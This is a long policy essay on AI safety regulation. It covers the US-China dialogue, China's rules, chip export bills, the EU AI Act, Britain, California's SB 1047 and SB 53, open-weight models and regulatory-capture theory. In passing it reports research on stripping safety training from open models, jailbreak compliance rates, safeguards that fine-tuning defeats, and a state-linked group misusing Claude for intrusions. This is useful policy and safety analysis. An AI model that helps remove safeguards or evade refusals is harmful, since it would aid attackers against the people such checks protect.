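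The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while the Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

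An incident channel could be useful if, for example, American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, because Washington would need a quick way to explain that it hadn't ordered an attack. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said the channel's value would depend on how the two sides define an "incident" and who answers at each end. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the governments to share methods for testing models before release. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the November meeting produced promises of more cooperation but no major breakthrough.

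Nobody knows whether China would accept binding limits on frontier models in return for American ones. The Trump administration is unlikely to propose such an exchange because it opposes binding limits itself.

China already regulates its own AI companies, and in one respect more strictly than any American state. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must go through a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. In practice, companies need official clearance before they launch. A 2024 technical standard sets out how they should test their models. For instance, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of permitted ones.

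Much of China's AI regulation is censorship. The 2023 measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and many of the forbidden questions are political. Other rules are closer to consumer protection. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. Rules on services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026. The December 2025 draft required providers to have a person take over a conversation if a user threatened suicide, and to remind users to take a break after two hours. Shortly before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable custom human-like agents.

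These rules do little about the dangers that worry supporters of frontier safety laws. The 2023 measures don't apply to models that a company hasn't offered to the public, so they wouldn't cover an accident like OpenAI's during internal testing. The premise that China wouldn't accept limits is partly right, since China has no frontier safety law that covers internal development and testing.

But China's experience also counts against the idea that any regulation would make a country lose the race. Chinese companies might have moved faster without the rules, but they have stayed within about six months of American companies while needing official clearance to launch and having far fewer chips.

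### Whether losing the lead would be worse

Some people who want slower development also worry about China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. They fear that an authoritarian government would then control the world's most powerful technology.

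Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make slowing down acceptable, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the implicit answer is always "larger". If she is right, the race argument would count against even a cheap and effective rule, however far ahead the United States was.

The value of a lead also depends on the type of danger. A lead helps against a hostile government that wants to use AI as a weapon, because defenders get the new abilities first. It helps much less against loss of control, because a system that escaped from an American laboratory would be just as dangerous if a Chinese laboratory were six months behind.

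If losing the lead and suffering an AI catastrophe were equally bad, a rule would be worth having if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than it raised the chance of losing the lead. A month's delay for an audit might be justified even if it reduced the risk of catastrophe only slightly, while a year's pause would have to reduce it a great deal. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be ten times worse than the catastrophe should require either measure to reduce that risk by ten times as much. Nobody has reliable numbers for any of this, so the fourth premise is mostly a judgement about which outcome to fear more.

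Some safety rules would also protect America's lead over China. One example is a law requiring developers to guard their models' weights, since anyone who copies the weights gets the model without having to train it. In another 80,000 Hours episode, host Rob Wiblin said it was entirely possible that the Chinese government was already stealing the weights of American models, though he gave no proof.

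### Chip export controls

Members of both parties have come much closer to agreeing on chips than on rules for developers. By early December 2026, congressional negotiators had approved adding three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the last approval they needed came from Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee. Congress had not yet voted on the final package.

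| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months, and limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track exported AI chips so that buyers can't secretly send them on to China |
| Match Act | Further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and require American permission to service restricted machines |

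The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed an earlier version of the AI Overwatch Act by 42 to 2 in January (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Johnson and Jeffries, who disagree about whether Congress should regulate AI developers, both supported putting chip restrictions in the defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

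The agreement is recent. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure from the defence bill. In November 2026, official records showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by May. Nvidia was also facing a scandal over its chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. The scandal may have helped the chip bills much as General Motors' treatment of Ralph Nader helped the car safety law.

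The security and competition arguments both support tighter controls on China's access to chips. People who want to win the AI race want China to have fewer chips, while people who want to slow AI down, such as Amodei, want a larger lead so that American companies can be careful without falling behind. Wiblin adds that tighter controls would strengthen the American position in any treaty negotiations.

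The controls may not work as well as both groups hope. Lea argues that Chinese engineers are getting more out of the hardware available to them, which weakens the effect of American restrictions. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could instead widen the gap to as much as nine months. China has threatened to retaliate against the latest restrictions, which could make cooperation on safety harder.

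Agreement on chips is also poor evidence that safety is a baseline requirement. The three bills restrict companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment, so a legislator can vote for all of them without agreeing that American developers should have to test their models, report accidents or allow audits.

### The European Union

The European Union has made frontier safety a legal duty. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Since August 2025, the law has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Some open models have lighter duties.

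The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but doesn't need a licence to release it.

In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, examine models itself, restrict or recall a model, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

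American and Chinese companies that sell their models in Europe already have to follow these rules. This further weakens the race argument, because an American law with similar duties would add less work than it seems to.

European politicians have wavered more on the rest of the AI Act. Businesses complained about its cost, and the technical standards they needed to comply were late. The EU responded with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, originally due in August 2026, will now start in December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices have moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The law also bans AI-generated intimate imagery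 and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

The EU postponed the high-risk duties, which mostly concern broader AI safety problems such as discrimination and faulty products, but kept the main duties for frontier models. This is some evidence that frontier safety can last as a legal minimum, since the European elections of June 2024 had produced a more right-wing Parliament than the one that passed the Act. The evidence is limited because Ursula von der Leyen remained president of the Commission, and the Commission's enforcement powers were only a few months old in December 2026.

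### Britain

Britain offers a clearer test because its governing party changed. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to crime and national security, excluding bias and freedom of speech. The institute still tests frontier models.

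But the institute was never a regulator, and companies give it access to their models voluntarily. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced a bill, and its September 2026 update on AI policy did not list one. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

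Britain's two largest parties have both accepted the goal of frontier safety and funded an agency to pursue it, but neither has imposed a safety duty on developers. China's Communist Party doesn't face competitive elections, so even if its AI rules last, that isn't evidence of whether they would survive a change of government.

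## Why open-source advocates object to safety rules

Safety law usually assumes that a manufacturer can fix problems with its product after selling it. A carmaker, for example, can contact owners and repair faulty brakes. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers has even more control, because it can look for suspicious requests, block a customer or withdraw the model within minutes. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up these powers, so it may be unable to obey a rule written with closed models in mind.

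*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developer can't see what people ask an open-weight model, because they run it on their own machines or on rented ones. Limiting a release to trusted users doesn't reliably solve this. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

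Users can also fine-tune an open model, which means training it further on new data. A hospital might do this to teach a model its own terminology, and a criminal might do it to train away the model's refusals. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

It is hard to decide who should be legally responsible when a modified model causes harm. If one helps someone break into a bank, lawmakers could hold the original developer liable, or the person who modified the model, the website that hosted it, or only the thief. Developers have little reason to be careful about what they publish if only the thief is liable. But making them liable for every modification may lead them to publish nothing, which is what open-source advocates fear.

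### California's SB 1047

This disagreement dominated the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure.

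Many open-source developers saw the shutdown clause as a ban on publishing weights, since nobody can switch off copies on other people's computers. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made this objection in Fortune in August 2024. She added that fear of liability would make developers hold back models that universities and start-ups depend on.

Andrew Ng, a former head of AI research at Baidu, objected to regulating a technology instead of its uses. He noted that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that its maker can't guarantee that nobody will put it in a bomb. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed any regulation of research and development and considered the fear of extinction an illusion. Meta, which gave away its Llama models, wrote to Wiener that developers would stop releasing open models if the law could hold them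 liable for how others used them.

Most of these critics had something to lose. LeCun worked for Meta, and Li had founded a start-up whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz. Critics said much the same about the other side, because the director of the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored the bill, had co-founded a company that sold safety testing. (He later gave up his stake.)

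The bill's supporters replied that the critics had misread it. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, developers would not have had to shut down copies that other people were running. Someone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a model would have had no duties under the bill. Developers would not have been responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. The bill could not have affected any open model then available. Meta's largest, released in July 2024, had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than two-fifths of the bill's threshold.

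The supporters were right about the shutdown clause in the final text, which applied only to models that the developer controlled, as did the duties to guard against theft and to report incidents. The critics had a better case on liability. Developers had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives" would cause critical harm, and derivatives included unmodified copies run by other people. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described the liability more narrowly, reporting that developers could be liable for harm caused by models they "directly control".

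A developer planning to publish a model's weights would therefore have had to consider what strangers might do with it after removing the safeguards. The developer could have published the weights unless the model could cause a catastrophe without those safeguards. In that case, publishing might have been illegal, even though a closed release of the same model with good filters was legal. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have demanded up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, plus any damages.

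The definition of a derivative appears to contain a drafting mistake. Read literally, it covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, although removing safeguards costs far less. The mistake would not have helped open developers much, because they had to explain in their safety plans how they tested for the removal of safeguards.

### The amendments, the veto and SB 53

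The objections had been stronger against earlier versions of SB 1047. The first version required a "full shutdown" capability without defining it. A redline published by LegiPlex shows that legislators added a definition and replaced a requirement to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of hazardous abilities with one to "provide reasonable assurance" that a model had none. In July, developers still had to give that assurance for derivative models as well as their own (Foley & Lardner, 2024).

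In August legislators changed the standard in SB 1047 from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". This mattered for open models because a developer can take reasonable precautions before publishing a model but can't guarantee what strangers will do with a copy. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, credits Anthropic with many of the August changes. Legislators also dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury, but kept a supervisory board with one seat for a member of the open-source community.

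The state senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. After the amendments, according to Bustamante, the assembly passed it by 48 to 16 and the senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Newsom's explanation of the veto, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), never mentions open source. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported an intense lobbying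 campaign by the technology industry, so the message may not give every reason for the veto.

Newsom's main objection to the bill was that small models can be as dangerous as large ones. If that is true, a better law would also cover small models, which are what most open-source developers make. His objection should therefore worry them more than the bill did.

Newsom then asked a group of experts, led by Li and two others, to propose a better approach. Their report emphasised transparency, and Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to follow it, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a "stricter version" of SB 53.

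SB 53 dropped the parts of SB 1047 that open-source advocates had most feared:

- the shutdown capability
- the duty of reasonable care over a model and its derivatives
- the ban on releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk

SB 53 also left out yearly audits and a requirement that cloud companies verify the identity of customers renting enough computing power to train a covered model. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, although Newsom had criticised thresholds based on size. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

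### The case for openness

Open-source advocates think that open models make AI safer and fairer, and that a law discouraging them has a downside even if it prevents some misuse.

One of the advocates' arguments is that open weights help research. An outside scientist who has the weights can examine what happens inside a model, remove a safeguard to see how the model behaves without it, and repeat an experiment years later. Closed developers regularly retire old models, and outsiders can then no longer check published results that relied on them. Closed models' filters also hinder some research. Kapoor and colleagues cite a project that simulated how people behave online, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have refused to write.

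Open models also let a hospital or bank keep data private by running the model on its own machines instead of sending records to another company. Competition among the companies that host an open model keeps prices down. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output from its open R1 model, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, which had similar test scores. DeepSeek may have accepted a loss to win customers, but anyone who could run R1 more cheaply was free to undercut it.

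Advocates worry most about the power of closed-model developers, who alone decide what their models will discuss. This power matters more as people rely on AI for information. DeepSeek's R1 followed Chinese censorship rules, so in February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained it to answer questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Perplexity didn't need DeepSeek's permission because the weights were public. Its users disliked the restriction it removed, but other people use much the same technique to remove safeguards against bioweapons, and no developer can publish weights that allow only the first kind of change.

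Kapoor and colleagues, who include employees of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, are more cautious about these benefits than many advocates. Weights alone don't reveal what data a model learned from, which limits scrutiny. Developers of open models rarely see how people use them, which makes the models harder to improve. Openness also does little to reduce concentration in the chip industry, and training remains expensive. They estimated that the computing for the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices, and frontier models cost far more.

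### Marginal risk

The same paper offers a way to judge the dangers. It measures marginal risk against closed models, search engines or older tools. A model that explains how a virus spreads adds nothing if Wikipedia explains it equally well. An assessment has six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
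3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal penalties.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could build new defences against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. In their own analysis, the risk added by open models depended on the kind of misuse. They thought open models added little to the risk of attackers automatically finding software flaws. They judged the added risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because open image models had already produced vast numbers of them, ran on ordinary laptops and had safeguards that users could easily remove.

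The paper acknowledges that its framework doesn't weigh the risks of a release against the benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. The framework also leaves out the possibility of AI systems escaping human control.

In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported to President Biden that there was not enough evidence either to restrict open-weight models or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. The NTIA chose to wait for better evidence, though advocates often cite its report as an endorsement of open models.

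The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was much more enthusiastic about open models. It called for a supportive environment for them, noting that start-ups could use them without depending on a closed provider. It also argued that American open models had geostrategic value because they could become a global standard. The plan let developers choose between an open and a closed release. The two administrations disagreed about most AI policy, but both declined to restrict open weights, although only the second treated spreading them as a goal.

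### Marginal risk today: the example of hacking

Much of the evidence behind the 2024 assessments is out of date, especially the evidence on hacking. Repeating the six steps now gives a less reassuring answer.

Suppose a criminal gang with some money and a few moderately skilled members wants to break into a hospital's network and hold its data to ransom. It downloads an open model and removes the safeguards. Gangs like this already attack hospitals without AI, using stolen passwords and free tools that search for known flaws. Hospitals defend themselves by using layers of security, so that one mistake doesn't expose everything, and by installing updates, though many are slow to do so.

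The evidence on the fourth step has changed most. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had used open models to find flaws automatically. Since then, the open model Kimi K3 has got about halfway through AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The test had no real defenders, so it doesn't prove that a gang could do the same to a hospital. But it is now hard to call the added risk low without further evidence.

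How much an open model adds depends on what one compares it with.

| Compared with | What a new open model adds for the gang |
|---|---|
| Free hacking tools without AI | Skills that its members lack, and much faster work |
| The best closed models | Freedom from monitoring and refusals, but about half a year later |
| Open models that the gang already has | Usually a modest improvement |

The fairest way to test a policy on open weights is to compare open models with closed ones, since closed models will exist anyway and criminals misuse them too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic noticed the attacks, closed the accounts and warned the victims. If the group had run an open model on its own computers, the model's developer would not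 have seen how it was being used.

Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find and repair flaws first. Open models trail closed ones by several months, and during that time the strongest tools are available only from companies that can choose their customers. This gives banks and software companies a real advantage, but a small hospital may not be a trusted customer of any of these companies, and may not install the repairs in time.

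The result therefore depends on assumptions, which belong in the sixth step. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly favour attackers. The first still seems reasonable. The other two are open questions, and the second is doubtful for poorly funded organisations.

The last row of the table can mislead if developers compare each new open model only with the previous one. Suppose each release raises an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points. Each would look almost harmless, but ten releases would raise the chance by 20 points. Advocates who use the marginal-risk argument need to measure from a fixed starting point, or the argument will justify any release that follows a slightly weaker one.

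### Testing open models and protecting them from modification

Independent tests suggest that leading Chinese open models have weaker safeguards than American models. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around refusals, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American AI to win, so its choice of comparisons deserves some scrutiny. Still, the gap is very large, and openness does not fully explain it, because the American models included OpenAI's open gpt-oss.

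Safeguards matter less if users can remove them, so OpenAI put gpt-oss through a more demanding test before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The result was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI did not rate as highly dangerous, and in biology it was only slightly better than existing open models. SB 1047 would have required roughly this kind of test for a larger model, and OpenAI's example shows that a developer can run one and then release the model.

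Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive fine-tuning, with mixed results. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024) reported protection that withstood thousands of steps of training meant to remove it. Later that year, Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the attack could defeat it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) described a more successful approach, which removed texts about biological threats before training began. The resulting models resisted 10,000 steps of training on such texts and performed normally on other subjects.

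These models were small, however, and they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt. Filtering is also unlikely to help much with hacking, because attacking software takes mostly the same knowledge as writing and repairing it. The research supports open releases with certain kinds of dangerous knowledge left out, but it doesn't yet provide a general way to make open weights safe.

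### How the law treats open releases

The EU AI Act has an exemption for open models, but in the United States neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill before the House, has one.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for open models | From some paperwork, but not for the most capable models | None | None |
| Duties on publishing the weights of a frontier model | The same testing and risk reduction as for a closed model | A public report by the day of release; large developers must also follow their safety plans | A public report, even if the model was already on sale in closed form |
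| Power to act after release | Regulators can restrict or recall the model | None specific to models | Emergency orders, which also cover modified versions |

The European exemption applies only to models under a free and open-source licence. In guidance issued in July 2025, the European Commission excluded licences that limit a model to research or restrict companies with many users, as Meta's Llama licence does. An exempt developer can skip the technical documentation but must still have a copyright policy and summarise its training data. The exemption leaves out the most capable models, so European law is more lenient than the American rules towards makers of small open models but stricter towards makers of large ones.

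The American rules mostly avoid requirements that developers cannot meet. Mayer Brown (2025) lists a duty under SB 53 to protect "unreleased model weights", so the duty ends when the developer releases them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) similarly limits its security duty to "nonpublic" weights.

The FRONTIER Act specifically names the release of a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which requires a new public report with any assessments of catastrophic risk. This seems sensible, because a model that was safe behind a company's filters may not be safe without them. The largest developers would also have to satisfy a licensed assessor that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. The assessor could count the benefits of openness, which the marginal-risk framework leaves out.

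An emergency order under the bill would cover fine-tuned or merged versions of a model, and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. Someone who had already downloaded the weights and worked independently of them could probably go on using the model. The government could stop the official downloads, which would help most in the first hours after a release.

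Two other clauses could cause trouble for open-source developers. The bill treats any unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report within 72 hours. If an open model's licence forbids removing its safeguards, each removal that the developer hears about might require a report. The bill also counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning when it measures a model against the threshold, so it may be unclear whether a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's very large open model becomes a frontier developer. SB 1047, the stricter bill, was clearer on this point because it set a separate threshold for fine-tuning.

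Other federal legislators prefer a European-style exemption for open-source models. Legisletter's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bipartisan House bill on training data that would exempt "fully open-source" models from its disclosure rules. It notes that the exemption could intensify the argument over which models qualify.

### Disagreements among open-source advocates

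Advocates have argued for years about what counts as open source. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI. To qualify, a developer must share not only the model's weights but also the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build something equivalent. Most of the well-known open-weight models don't meet this definition. Meta rejected it as too strict, while some free-software campaigners thought it too lax because it doesn't require developers to share the data itself. A legal exemption for "open source" might cover nearly every downloadable model under the loosest definition, but would be of little use to companies like Meta under the strictest.

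Open-source advocates disagree about regulation. LeCun opposed rules on research and development in principle. Mozilla, Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI criticised SB 1047 without rejecting all regulation. Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who co-founded Creative Commons to help people share their work freely, signed a letter supporting the bill. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose limits on open weights but support transparency and incident reporting, so they could accept much of SB 53.

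EleutherAI does not fit neatly on either side of the dispute. It publishes models, data and code more fully than Meta does, yet its researchers helped produce *Deep Ignorance*, which involved deciding that an open model should not learn certain things. Some advocates would call that responsible engineering. Others would object that it lets a developer decide what information everyone else's model is trained on, when open weights were supposed to spread that power.

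Commercial interests divide the movement too. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open source the path forward for AI and pointed out that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models. A year later he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Universities and volunteers can't afford to train frontier models, so they depend on companies to publish them, and those companies can stop for their own reasons even if no safety law requires it.

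## Whether safety rules protect the largest AI companies

A company that sells access to a closed model would profit if the law made it harder to publish open weights. Critics suspect this is why some closed developers ask for regulation. Economists have studied such regulatory capture in other industries for decades.

### Stigler's theory and Yandle's bootleggers

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit. American oil companies wanted import quotas that cost the country at least $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to them. Stigler's explanation was that existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refiner. Rules that keep newcomers out don't have that drawback, so he expected any industry with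 enough political power to seek them. Federal regulators had not let a single new major airline start since 1938. In interstate trucking, companies applied for more than 5,000 new licences a year while the number of licensed carriers fell.

Stigler also tested the idea on truck weight limits in the early 1930s, when railways were losing business to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, limits were stricter where railway journeys were short, which is where trucks threatened the railways most.

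People now cite Stigler's article as the main source of the idea of "regulatory capture", though it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. ProMarket, a publication of the research centre named after Stigler, published the criticism that he overclaimed by writing that industries acquire regulation "as a rule".

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle explained how such rules win public support. As a government economist in the 1970s, he expected companies to welcome his attacks on costly regulations, but found that some feared he would succeed. His example was the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal alcohol without competition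 for a day.

### Andreessen and Sacks apply the theory to AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to Congress that a federal agency should oversee AI, and Microsoft's president suggested something similar, as Mehlman and Perault recount. Andreessen (2023) responded a few weeks later in *Why AI Will Save the World* by applying Yandle's theory. His Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and his bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source developers. He added that paid safety researchers were probably bootleggers too. As evidence that the bootleggers win, he cited the growth of the largest banks after the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

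Andreessen had interests of his own. In *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate*, Confino (2023) reported his claim that big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel" and noted that he sat on the board of Meta, one of the biggest. His firm, a16z, declined to name the companies he meant. It has kept making the argument, and its essay *The Precautionary Empire* presents the firm's political spending as a way to protect newcomers.

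David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, made the charge against Anthropic on 14 October 2025. He was replying to a post in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, had called AI a "real and mysterious creature". According to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025), Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

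Anthropic's chief executive replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), writing that managing AI's effects should be "a matter of policy over politics". He said that Anthropic preferred a single national standard and had supported California's SB 53 only because Congress was too slow. Anthropic had also proposed an early version of the law's exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million. Its own revenue was running at about $7 billion a year, so it was supporting rules that it would have to follow itself. Amodei added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

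Sacks widened his attack in 2026. In August he objected to a proposal for a body like FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, to test AI models before release. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that he called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In September, after Amodei called for slower development, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without new rules, since they set the pace. If they refused, he wrote in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

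Sacks's challenge has some force, because a company that believes its next model is too dangerous can stop building it today. But a company that slows down alone falls behind its rival, and Sacks opposed the antitrust exemption that the two companies would probably need to slow down together. His advice works only if each company trusts the other to slow down without an agreement.

### What the theory predicts

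Suppose a large AI developer makes 40 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, and a new rule costs each covered company $10 million a year. If the rule drives away start-ups that would have taken $50 million of its sales a year, the developer gains $20 million and pays $10 million, so it has a financial reason to lobby for the rule. If the rule exempts those start-ups, the developer pays $10 million and gains nothing.

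If the developer cares only about profit, three predictions follow:

- It will favour rules that are costly for new competitors.
- It will oppose exemptions for small companies.
- It will resist rules that bind only large developers like itself.

The positions that OpenAI and Anthropic took on the main proposals give a partial test.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
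| SB 1047 (2024) | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Opposed it and asked for federal rules instead | Withheld support at first, then judged the amended bill probably worth its costs |
| SB 53 (2025) | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million | Warned the governor against driving start-ups away, without naming the bill | Endorsed it and its exemptions |
| National rules (2026) | Depends on the text | Called for mandatory rules | Asked for transparency rules and outside audits |

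### How the predictions compare with the record

The third prediction was most accurate for SB 1047, which placed nearly all its duties on large developers. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Senator Wiener that it supported some of the bill's aims but that only the federal government should regulate frontier models. Google and Meta also raised objections, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, opposed the bill too. Most of the big companies therefore took the same side as the start-ups' investors, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bill was a plan by big companies to crush start-ups.

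Anthropic's position was more mixed. In its first letter, it declined to support SB 1047 as written but proposed amendments. After legislators adopted many of them, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, though it was "not certain of this". Amodei later said the company had "mixed feelings" because precise tests would quickly go out of date, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. A company counting on the bill to protect it from competition would probably have been more enthusiastic.

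Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 counts against the second and third predictions, at least for that company, because the law bound Anthropic and exempted smaller rivals. OpenAI's conduct was closer to the third prediction. Its August 2025 letter to Newsom warned against rules that might push start-ups out of California, although SB 53's main duties fell on large developers. AiNews' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, called the letter "filled with misleading garbage".

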